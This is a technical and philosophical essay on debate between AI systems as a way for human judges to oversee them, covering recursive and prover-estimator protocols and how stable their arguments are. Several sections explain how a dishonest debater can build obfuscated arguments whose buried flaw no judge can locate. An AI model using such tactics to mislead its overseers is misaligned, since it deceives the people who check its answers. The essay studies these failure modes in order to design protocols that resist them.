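The same argument works for any other property, which gives uniform reflection for S. The judge can use uniform reflection to conclude that the dosing program is safe for every input, but only after establishing that S proves safety for each input, perhaps by finding a recipe for the proofs.

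Together, the two principles require uniform reflection and nothing stronger, though each requires little alone. Invariance is compatible with the view that accepting a theory commits people only to its theorems. Axiomatic reflection alone adds nothing to the usual form of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. Łełyk and Nicolai also argue that both principles preserve justification, so that a person with good grounds for S has good grounds for its reflection principle. If so, a judge who is entitled to endorse S is entitled to endorse its reflection principle, as well as committed to it.

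The process can then repeat, because S together with its reflection principle is a new theory with its own reflection principle. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, show that the repetitions continue through infinitely many rounds and beyond. If they are right, nobody who accepts such a theory could finish writing down all their commitments.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) gives a shorter argument for local reflection. Brauer calls a claim mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Grounds for doubting a theorem are also grounds for doubting the axioms that prove it, so if the axioms are certain, there can be no plausible scenario in which they prove something false. The argument also requires that the person who accepts the axioms has a description of them and recognises it as a description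 of what they accept. Certainty is a high standard. Brauer notes that tests showing a number is very probably prime leave mathematical room for doubt because they have a known error rate.

### Dissent from the thesis

Dean doubts that the thesis holds in general. He calls a theory epistemically stable if someone could have a coherent reason for accepting it that doesn't oblige them to accept anything the theory can't prove. For example, a person might accept elementary arithmetic because its claims about finite combinations of symbols seem evident, while doubting stronger forms of mathematical induction. Georg Kreisel showed that elementary arithmetic plus its uniform reflection principle is equivalent to Peano arithmetic, which contains induction for every property its language can express. The thesis would therefore commit this person to the stronger forms of induction they doubt.

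Two of Dean's examples are actual positions in the philosophy of mathematics. Daniel Isaacson holds that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are evident from our grasp of the whole numbers, and that truths the axioms cannot prove require ideas from outside arithmetic. William Tait describes a finitist, who accepts only reasoning about finite objects. From outside the finitist's position, we can see that everything the finitist accepts is provable in a theory called primitive recursive arithmetic, but the finitist cannot formulate that theory as a whole.

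Łełyk and Nicolai reply that nobody can accept Peano arithmetic without a general idea of what its axioms are, and that this idea is enough for their two principles to apply. They suggest that the finitist works within the theory without believing it as a whole. Brauer agrees about the finitist, who has no description of the theory to recognise. But Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis, and defends a slightly weaker one.

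Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza had earlier looked for a compromise in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*. They argued that even people like Isaacson are committed to a theory of truth with compositional axioms and to the claim that all their own axioms are true. For Peano arithmetic in its usual form, these additions prove nothing new about numbers. Łełyk and Nicolai later pointed out that the additions do prove a good deal that is new if one writes the same theory as elementary arithmetic plus its reflection principle. Unless commitments can depend on how the axioms are written, the compromise leads back to the full thesis.

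Cezary Cieśliński disagrees about what accepting a theory involves. In *Minimalism and the generalisation problem* (2018) and an earlier book, he replaces Horwich's psychological notions with that of a "believable" claim. Roughly, a claim is believable if there is a reason for it that would normally be good enough. To accept a theory is to believe that all of its theorems are believable. One of his axioms is that a general claim is believable if it is believable that each of its cases is believable. From his axioms he derives uniform reflection, repeated any finite number of times.

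But a person isn't always bound to believe a believable claim, since there may be other reasons against it. A claim and its negation can even both be believable. Łełyk and Nicolai therefore think that the account can't support the thesis as they understand it. They also object to its rule that anything proved in the theory of believability is itself believable. They argue that Cieśliński explains why proofs in the original theory are good reasons, but not why proofs in the theory of believability are. Limiting the rule to one use on theorems of the original theory removes all the interesting results. Głowacki and Łełyk are more favourable, and conclude that the formal results support believability over its main rivals, though it can't do everything Cieśliński wanted for deflationism.

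Cieśliński's idea of acceptance seems the most realistic of these for judges of AI systems. Very few judges are certain of a list of axioms, but a judge who accepts a source usually thinks its statements are worth relying on unless something counts against them.

### What follows for the judge

The statement about retractions covers only 99 trials, but a judge who accepts a checking procedure as sound has endorsed far more. Suppose an automatic checker compares statements with a medical database and passes those that match. "Whatever the checker passes is true" covers even statements in reports that nobody has written yet. On the disquotational account, a judge who endorses this generalisation is committed to each statement as soon as the checker passes it, as with any other blind endorsement. But a judge could endorse every statement the checker had ever passed, one by one, without being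 committed to the checker's soundness.

The implicit commitment thesis seems to supply the missing step for only some checkers, because Łełyk and Nicolai's proof concerns theories with exact rules and enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. A program that verifies mathematical proofs comes close to this. If the judge accepts the program's axioms and rules, the judge is committed to the correctness of whatever they prove, but not to the claim that the programmers implemented the rules without a bug. If the judge reads each proof and finds it convincing but has never considered the axioms as a whole, the judge resembles Tait's finitist and has no commitment about the next proof.

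The database checker, by contrast, makes mistakes. If it wrongly passes one statement in a thousand, the judge can be 99.9 per cent sure of any statement it passes. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand passes is wrong is about 63 per cent. A fallible judge may therefore reasonably accept each of the thousand statements and still refuse to call the checker sound. Zhang and Horsten's rule does not support calling it sound, because the rule requires proof of each case and not just high confidence. On Cieśliński's account, the judge can accept the checker in a weaker sense, by treating a pass as normally a good enough reason to accept a statement. A retraction notice for trial 41 would then override the pass, but the judge could keep using the checker.

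If commitment means being answerable to challenges, the judge who endorses the claim about the dosing program must be ready to defend it for any input that a colleague names. Running the program on that input would answer the challenge only for that input. But if the last line of the code compares the calculated dose with the safe maximum and returns whichever is smaller, the judge can defend the claim for every whole number without running the program. This is the kind of uniform reason that Horwich had in mind. A judge who has only a million successful tests can defend a prediction about the next input, but has no comparable defence of the claim about all inputs.

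## What a debate verdict says about claims nobody examined

A judge who can't test every input to the dosing program can ask an opponent to look for one that produces an unsafe dose. If a capable opponent searches and finds none, the judge has a reason to believe that no such input exists, even without testing them all. Debate between AI systems relies on this kind of reason. The judge sees very little of the answer, so most of the support for it comes from the expectation that an opponent would have challenged any false part.

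### How a recursive debate works

In the debate about how many of the 99 trials favour the drug, one side keeps splitting whichever group the other side disputes. This is a recursive debate. The original example from Irving and colleagues is a count of prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Count claimed | How the debater splits it | What the opponent attacks |
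|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and then whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 times 5, the debater loses. Longer ranges need few extra rounds, because forty splits are enough for about a trillion numbers.

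The judge learns nothing from this result about the claim that there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is correct. In human debate competitions, speakers lose points if they leave any opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues drop that rule, so a debater can lose over one refuted claim. So a judge who rejects the total of seven rejects a conjunction without taking a position on most of its parts.

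### Why one path can support the whole tree

Suppose the debater had correctly claimed six primes. The opponent could attack any range, but the debater could always answer with true counts, and the judge would end up checking a true claim about a single number. That check supports the total for the following reason:

1. If a count is false and the counts for its two halves add up to it, at least one of those is false too.
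2. An ideal opponent attacks a false one.
3. The disputed claim therefore stays false after every split, until it concerns a single number and the judge sees that it is false.
4. So if the claim about the single number is true, the original count was true.

Step 2 takes the place of everything the judge didn't read. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

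Step 1 depends on how the parts combine. Irving and colleagues say the procedure works perfectly when the parts combine through a simple operation such as addition, but may not when a judge has to weigh several lines of evidence. If an argument rests on many weak pieces of evidence, an opponent could always find one that proves little by itself. They suggest debaters should state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

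### From universal claims to PSPACE

"Alaska is the best place for a holiday" is a claim about every other destination, and no judge could compare them all. In a debate, the opponent has to name one that is better. In Irving and colleagues' example, the opponent names Bali, the first debater answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the opponent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Debate thus turns a claim about every case into a challenge to find one where it fails. For the dosing program, the opponent names one whole number and the judge runs the program on it.

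Suppose two debaters disagree about the claim "There is a dose that is safe for every patient." The defender names a dose, the opponent names a patient, and the judge checks whether that dose is safe for that patient. The defender gets a move for each "there is" in a claim, and the opponent gets one for each "for every." With more moves, the same judge can settle harder questions, which computer scientists group into complexity classes.

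| Moves before the judge decides | Form of the claim | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can tell directly | P |
| One | There is an x that the judge accepts | NP |
| Two | There is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts the pair | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | "There is" and "for every" keep alternating | PSPACE |

P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE limits the computer's memory in the same way but not its time, so the computer can take exponentially many steps.

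Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, optimal debate gives the right answer with a suitable polynomial-time judge. The proof is short because a standard result already shows that every such problem can be written in the alternating form in the last row, followed by a quick check. The debaters supply the values and the judge does the check. The debater on the correct side can win whatever the other says. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

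### What the judge has to take for granted

A judge who endorses the count of six has checked only one number. The judge accepts the rest on the belief that the opponent would have successfully attacked any stated count that was false. With ideal debaters this belief is true, and it supports the unexamined counts as well as the total. If there had not been four primes from 0 to 7, the opponent would have attacked the count for that range and the judge would not have accepted the answer. The judge's acceptance therefore meets Nozick's condition that a person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. But no one has stated how many primes there are from 0 to 3, so the judge has not endorsed a count for that range.

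Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, asks how a judge could come to believe this about the opponent. In Demski's example, people can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the total of a long list. Suppose the list has 64 numbers, and one debater says that they add up to 900, with 500 in the first half and 400 in the second. After five splits, the judge reaches a pair of numbers to add. At each split, the judge can also check that the two claimed subtotals add up to the claimed total, as 500 and 400 make 900. The other 62 numbers affect these checks only through subtotals that the debaters supplied.

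A judge who trusts neither debater should therefore remain undecided about the total. A judge who already trusts the first debater will accept 900 immediately, and may dismiss an error in one pair as a slip. Neither judge gives the debaters much reason to split their claims honestly. A judge could instead treat unchallenged subtotals as correct and any exposed error as decisive. Early in training, though, many unchallenged subtotals will be wrong, because the opponent hasn't yet learned to find mistakes.

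In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski says this rule assumes that at least one debater is honest. One reply to the essay distinguishes this from trusting whatever a debater says. If the debaters give different subtotals, the judge doesn't know which to trust, but if one gives a subtotal and the other doesn't dispute it, the judge can rely on it. That is a good answer once both debaters are well trained, but it doesn't explain how they become well trained.

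Demski thinks it may be easier to train debaters to avoid claims that one reply can refute than claims that take a long series of replies to refute. If a judge could rely on debaters to avoid only the first kind, the judge could accept a proposed delivery route, because one wrong distance would discredit it. The judge would have no reason to accept the result of an enormous calculation.

### Strong and weak factored cognition

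Debate also requires that answers break down into parts a person can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related proposal, factored cognition, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. In a comment on Demski's essay, Rohin Shah distinguished two hypotheses about when this is possible.

- **Strong hypothesis:** For any question, a person can either answer it correctly or divide it into sub-questions and combine their answers into the correct one.
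- **Weak hypothesis:** For any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of sub-questions that supports it. A person can verify each answer at the bottom of the tree, and can verify every other answer given correct answers to the questions directly below it. The person never approves a wrong answer when the answers below it are right.

Iterated amplification, a training method related to debate, depends on the strong hypothesis, which requires a person to find the sub-questions. As Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks, then train another to imitate the person working with the first model's help. Debate needs only the weak hypothesis because the debaters find the tree of sub-questions, though they must be capable enough to do so.

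Demski wanted to defend debate without assuming either hypothesis, and assumed instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show a person what is wrong with it, and that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. Shah replied that this already gives a tree of the kind the weak hypothesis describes. To support an answer, a person asks for the best objection to it, then for the best objection to that objection, and so on until no good objection remains. But the person must take on faith the leaves that answer "What is the best objection to this?"

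Demski objected that the weak hypothesis requires a person to verify every leaf, and nobody can verify that an objection is the best one, because that depends on everything the debaters could have said. Shah answered that these leaves are true when both debaters play optimally, and proposed a version of the hypothesis that treats them as verified automatically. Demski granted that a person with a fully trained debate system has something like an oracle for such leaves, but offered a counterexample in which Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates and no evidence of the meal survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer to a question about Plato's lunch that day, but no tree of arguments supports it.

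Shah agreed that debate would not produce "fish", and explained that the argument was about answers that debaters could justify. Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumption doesn't imply the weak hypothesis. Demski conceded that the essay's scoring rule, which took two points from a refuted debater and gave the opponent only one, would help only under rather strange assumptions. They also agreed that if every argument has a defeater, even the honest ones, sufficiently clever debaters have no reason to prefer honesty. Demski then had to rely on good objections being easier to find than misleading ones.

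Demski's point about the leaves applies to the drug report. The judge can see that the opponent didn't object to the statement that the drug doesn't interact with warfarin, but can't see whether a good objection exists. Taking that leaf on faith means trusting that the opponent would have raised a good objection if there had been one.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They recruited judges who answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't have solved the problem themselves.

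The researchers fixed several faults in the rules as they went along. Dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit lists of claims. Some used ambiguous words and chose the meaning later, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that hasn't seen anything after the ambiguous statement. With human debaters, a teammate plays the copy. Dishonest debaters could also make only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, so the opponent may also dispute whether the claims support the conclusion.

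Barnes and Christiano found no way to fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often construct a large argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. The honest debater could say only that there was an error somewhere and that any particular step was probably fine. Barnes and Christiano think such arguments are possible for all the physics questions they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. In their examples, there was no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step.

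Honest arguments could look much the same. When the researchers expanded less than half of two honest arguments, each already had about thirty steps. On the bottom-level step where the debaters disagreed most, one was roughly 100 per cent confident and the other 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. If thirty independent steps are each 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74 per cent.

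This is good evidence that people can make such arguments, but weaker evidence about how hard the flaws are to find, because the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for them. It was also less clear that dishonest debaters needed obfuscation in debates without a fixed structure, where they had plenty of other tactics.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building an obfuscated argument. The debater picks a sub-claim that would support the answer and that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues both that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these in the same way. Suppose F is the false conclusion, and nobody knows whether X, Y or Z is true. The debater first claims "X" and "if X, then F". Exactly one of these is false, since F is false. Splitting both of them again, with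 the help of Y and Z, gives four claims:

- (a) If Y, then X.
- (b) If (a) is true, then X.
- (c) If Z, then "if X, then F".
- (d) If (c) is true, then "if X, then F".

| What is actually the case | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| X is false and Y is true | (a) |
| X is false and Y is false | (b) |
| X is true and Z is true | (c) |
| X is true and Z is false | (d) |

The four claims together imply F, so one of them must be false, but a debater who doesn't know about X, Y and Z can't tell which. Each further round doubles the number of claims, so there are 1,024 after ten rounds, and still only one is false.

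In Barnes and Christiano's view, this undermines the hope raised by the PSPACE theorem. They had used cross-examination to extend the theorem to questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. But if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only the conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. The corresponding complexity class is MA, which contains questions for which one party can write a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check quickly using random choices.

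### A product of two large primes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from number theory. Let N be the product of two large random primes that someone else has kept secret. Quick tests can show that N isn't prime without finding either of them. If p is an odd prime, then 2 to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that it is 7 times 13. The Miller–Rabin test improves on this idea. Factoring a large N is so much harder that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it.

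Suppose N is the product of two primes, and a dishonest debater claims that N is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into q intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of N. The intervals only need to cover the numbers from 2 to the square root of N, because the smaller prime must be in that range. The larger prime is outside it, so exactly one of the q claims is false. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that at most two claims are false if the intervals run up to N.

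Both debaters can run the quick test, so both know that one of the claims is false. But the opponent can identify it only by finding roughly where the factor is, which is as hard as factoring N if the debate continues to ever smaller intervals. If q is 1,000 and the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, every later claim the opponent can attack is true. If it's right, the opponent still has to guess again at the next split. For RSA-2048, a well-known challenge number, blind guessing would have about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of ending at the factor.

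A judge who decides by the last claim examined will therefore almost certainly endorse "N is prime", and with it all 1,000 claims about intervals. The judge should reject the conjunction of those claims, because the test has refuted it. But each claim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, so the judge has no reason to reject any of them individually. This resembles the lottery case in which a journal has retracted exactly one of the 99 trials. The judge can firmly reject the conjunction without taking a position on any particular interval. Under the rules of a recursive debate, however, the opponent has to choose a part to attack and cannot object only to the combination.

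Barnes and Christiano's rules partly solve this by letting debaters state how likely one claim is if another is true. With two intervals, the opponent can say that the first claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that if it is true, the second is certainly false. The opponent can therefore tell the judge that at least one of the claims is false without having to say which.

The judge still needs a reason to believe the opponent rather than the debater. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest debater presents the result of the quick test, a lemma, and an argument that the lemma proves the test reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain an error that is impossible to locate, so each side now accuses the other of a hidden error. If the judge checks steps at random, every step of the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step of the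 dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, because a judge could learn that errors in such a proof are much easier to find than factors of N. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference.

They think a judge can still trust an argument that is small enough to search, or one that stays correct unless it contains many errors. The argument that most of the 99 trials favour the drug can be of the second kind. If the AI system lists 66 trials as favourable, at least 17 of those listings must be wrong for the conclusion to be false. If 17 are wrong, ten random checks would find an error about 96 per cent of the time. Ten random checks among the 1,000 intervals would find the false claim only 1 per cent of the time.

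### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by giving up recursion. In the simplest version of their protocol:

1. The first debater writes out the entire argument, in steps that a person could judge.
2. The opponent points to one step as faulty.
3. The judge checks only that step. The first debater wins if it is correct and loses if it isn't.

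Each honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument, while the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest side wins even if the other side has unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument fails because its false step is written down in a form that a person could judge, so an opponent who works through all the steps will find it. To argue in this way that RSA-2048 is prime, a debater would have to write out a check of about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors. An honest debater who says that it isn't prime needs only the quick test's calculations and a proof that the test works.

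The judge still relies on the opponent, but only to check the argument and report a bad step. Every step is also explicit, so endorsing the argument as correct commits the judge to all T steps, just as endorsing the drug report commits the judge to its twenty facts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to questions on which human judges disagree. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves one out because of a clear flaw in its methods. The system must estimate how likely a person is to agree about the flaw. If its estimate is three quarters and the opponent objects, human raters look at the study. The system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

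The proof holds only if small changes in the raters' answers can't change the final result much. The number of judgements needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of the result's sensitivity to those changes. At a sensitivity of 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although the constants in such proofs are often far larger than needed in practice.

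The protocol's main drawback is that everything has to be written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their later paper that, for a large software change, the AI system would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some arguments may be too long for this. An AI system can sometimes answer a question quickly by using patterns it learned in training, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the possibility that an argument for the answer that people could follow would be as long as the training data. The 2023 protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

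Recursion would make the argument much shorter. Suppose the system's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps, but a debate that expands only the disputed step needs about 2,000. But the opponent may not be able to tell which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, so obfuscated arguments become possible again.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the opponent test whether the first debater can answer such questions. In the prime example, the opponent multiplies two secret primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of the debater. The opponent knows the factors, so it can expose a false claim that there are none. The test works only if the opponent can make questions with known answers that look like the real ones, and for some problems based on cryptography this is impossible in practice.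 The debater might also reply "I don't know". When a reader raised this, the researchers said that they would need a way to show that the two questions were equally hard, and did not have one. A later protocol, prover-estimator debate, instead has the opponent assign probabilities to the sub-claims, so it doesn't have to know which one is false.

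## Debate protocols that measure how much the answer depends on each sub-claim

In the debate about the product of two secret primes, the opponent knows that one of the 1,000 intervals contains a factor, but loses because the rules make it pick one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent can report that something on the list is false but no item stands out. Their protocol is useful only if the answer doesn't depend on small errors in its sub-claims, and a later protocol uses a number that measures this dependence. The number depends on the aggregator, the rule for combining the parts, so it is also relevant to which parts a judge has to defend.

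### Probabilities instead of verdicts

In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers a question and breaks the answer into sub-claims. The estimator never attacks a sub-claim and only gives probabilities. It starts with one for the main claim, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
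2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
3. The protocol tests what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses in proportion.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

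In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim, and the protocol compares the estimator's estimate with that decision. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small opening reward, which increases with the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover correctly claims that the drug's half-life is 12 hours and that regulators approved it in 2019, and the estimator gives this claim a probability of only 20 per cent. The prover says this is too low. If the estimator now truthfully rates both parts as certain, the whole claim must be certain too, and the prover gains from the 80-point gap between that and the first estimate. To avoid the gap, the estimator has to spread 80 points of doubt over the two parts, so one part must get at least 40. The prover picks that part and the judge looks it up. The estimator's error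 can halve each round, but the protocol doubles the stakes each round, so the estimator gains nothing by delaying an honest estimate.

### What a hidden error earns

Suppose one of the report's twenty facts is false, the prover claims all twenty are right, and neither side can tell which one is wrong. The estimator gives each fact a 95 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Together, these estimates imply that the prover's claim is false. That is consistent with the low probability the estimator gives that claim, so the prover gains nothing from comparing the two.

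The prover then has to pick a fact, say statement 17, and bet that 95 per cent is too low. In 19 cases out of 20, the statement is true and the prover gains 5 points. In the other case it loses 95, so its average gain is zero. With q sub-claims, even a successful bet earns only 1/q of the stake, or a thousandth for the 1,000 intervals. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimator's figure is off by at most 1/q².

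The estimator has rejected a conjunction while remaining confident of every conjunct, much like the author in Makinson's preface paradox.

A prover that knew where the error was could do better by picking a true fact every time and taking 5 points without risk. When a reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) raised this, Irving replied that the two sides need similar abilities, as two copies of one model would have. The protection fails if the prover is a stronger model.

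The proof that a good enough estimator exists starts with one that considers every combination of answers equally likely. It adjusts the estimator's figures whenever the prover could tell them from the truth on average, and it shows that these adjustments soon end. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure in practice. The bound on the estimator's size also grows eightfold with every extra sub-claim, which for twenty sub-claims is a factor of more than 10¹⁸.

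Ordinary training may not find such an estimator. Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train one in *When Debate Fails*, using questions about long reading passages and models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained the estimator to match the verdicts of stronger models, which stood in for the human judge, and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates. In the main runs, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 50 per cent at every level. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation, and it is a weak test of hidden errors because they kept the debates shallow and built no arguments with deliberately buried flaws. The results do show that proving a good estimator exists is not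 enough to tell us how to train one.

### Stability

The two-fact example worked because spreading the estimator's error across two facts could only halve it. With twenty facts, an estimator could be completely wrong about the whole report but only 5 points wrong about each fact, which would leave the prover very little error to expose in any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A step in an argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, for every ε, the estimator's implied probability for the whole is within ρ × ε of the correct answer whenever its probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the correct answer. The correct answer is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. ρ is 2 for a conjunction of two true facts and 20 for a conjunction of twenty.

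Their theorem has two halves.

- **Completeness:** If the prover knows the correct answer to every sub-claim and every step is ρ-stable, an honest prover earns at least a certain positive reward, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to roughly that same amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only within the bound above.

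A prover that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly can therefore expect little more than 70 per cent of the reward an honest prover would get. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest prover, though an honest prover may lose its reward if its argument is unstable.

The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability. The 2025 version limited the estimator's errors in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that trial 41 favours the drug given particular results for trials 1 to 40. The corrected version limits errors in marginal probabilities, such as the chance that trial 41 favours the drug when the other trials' results are not taken as given. The change matters a great deal when errors can occur together.

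Suppose that 66 of the 99 trials favour the drug, and that the estimator is at most 10 percentage points off on each. It takes 17 errors to overturn the majority. If the 10-point limit applies to conditional probabilities, then in the worst case each of the 66 trials has an independent 10 per cent chance of error, and the probability of 17 or more errors is about 1 in 5,000. If the limit applies only to marginal probabilities, the estimator can assign a 39 per cent chance to 17 of the 66 trials, chosen at random, all being unfavourable. Each trial then has only about a 10 per cent chance of being unfavourable (0.39 × 17/66), but the estimator is 39 points off about the majority. A majority vote can therefore multiply errors by nearly four under the new definition, although it seemed to make them almost disappear under the old one.

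### Aggregators and sensitive blocks

In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this kind of stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. This quantity comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) traces it to work by Avishay Tal in 2013. Li and colleagues base a simpler debate protocol on fractional block sensitivity.

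An aggregator is a procedure that takes a claim, a list of sub-claims and a yes or no for each sub-claim, and returns a yes or no for the claim. If the answers for the sub-claims are all correct, the answer for the claim must be correct too. Everyone agrees on the aggregator before the debate, and it may reject a list that doesn't clearly settle the claim.

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all the answers at once reverses the aggregator's answer. When a debater says that all twenty facts are right, any single fact is a sensitive block, because reversing it changes the aggregator's answer from yes to no. If a debater lists 66 of the 99 trials as favourable to show that most are, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, since reversing them leaves 49, which is less than half.

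Fractional block sensitivity is the optimal value of a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a total under linear constraints. Every linear program has a partner problem, called its dual, and here both have the same optimal value.

| | What gets a weight | Constraint | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | Each sensitive block B gets a weight w(B) ≥ 0 | For each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1 | Make the sum of all w(B) as large as possible |
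| Dual program | Each sub-claim i gets a weight t(i) ≥ 0 | For each sensitive block, the weights of its sub-claims add up to at least 1 | Make the sum of all t(i) as small as possible |

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks together and the second as hitting all of them. One can also think of them as a game of hide-and-seek. A dishonest debater hides errors by choosing a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights w, and an opponent looks for them by choosing a sub-claim at random, in proportion to the weights t. If the optimal value is ρ, the debater can keep each sub-claim's chance of being wrong to at most 1/ρ, and the opponent can have at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error wherever the debater hid them.

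For the drug report, the best weights are easy to find.

| The debater's claim | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Best weights for the search | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 facts are right | 1 | 1 for each fact | 20 |
| Most of the 99 trials favour the drug, and 66 do | 17 | 1/17 for each of the 66 | 66/17, about 3.9 |
| Most of the 99 trials favour the drug, and 50 do | 1 | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |

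In the middle row, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 trials, so its weights add up to at least 1. No smaller total would work, because the original program also reaches 66/17 if it gives equal weight to every possible set of 17 trials. The trials the debater lists as unfavourable get no weight, because errors in them could only strengthen the conclusion.

The statement that no journal has retracted any of the 99 trials has a sensitivity of 99. When claims rest on separate sub-claims, the sensitivity of their conjunction is the sum of their sensitivities. The whole report, with 66 trials listed as favourable, therefore has a sensitivity of about 123. An opponent searching it optimally would use about 81 per cent of its checks on retractions, 16 per cent on the twenty facts and 3 per cent on the results of the trials.

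### Searching at random

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, both sides agree on a limit ρ and a number of levels d. At each level:

1. The debater splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. The debater loses if these answers don't yield the answer already given for the current claim.
2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity. If it is above ρ, the debater loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, in proportion to the weights t, and the debater has to defend the answer given for it at the next level.

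After d levels, a human judge decides the last sub-claim, and the debater wins if the judge agrees with the debater's answer.

If the debater's original answer is wrong, the debater loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The proof follows the wrong answer down the tree:

1. Suppose the debater's answer to the current claim is wrong and passes both checks. At least one of the answers for the sub-claims must then be wrong, because correct answers would have made the aggregator return the correct one.
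2. Take the set of all the sub-claims that the debater answered wrongly. Reversing those answers makes every answer correct, which reverses the result for the current claim. The set is therefore a sensitive block.
3. The weights t in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ.
4. The opponent therefore picks a wrongly answered sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.
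5. If it does, the debater has to defend a wrong answer at the next level too. The chance that this happens at all d levels is at least 1/ρ multiplied by itself d times, and the judge then sees a wrong answer.

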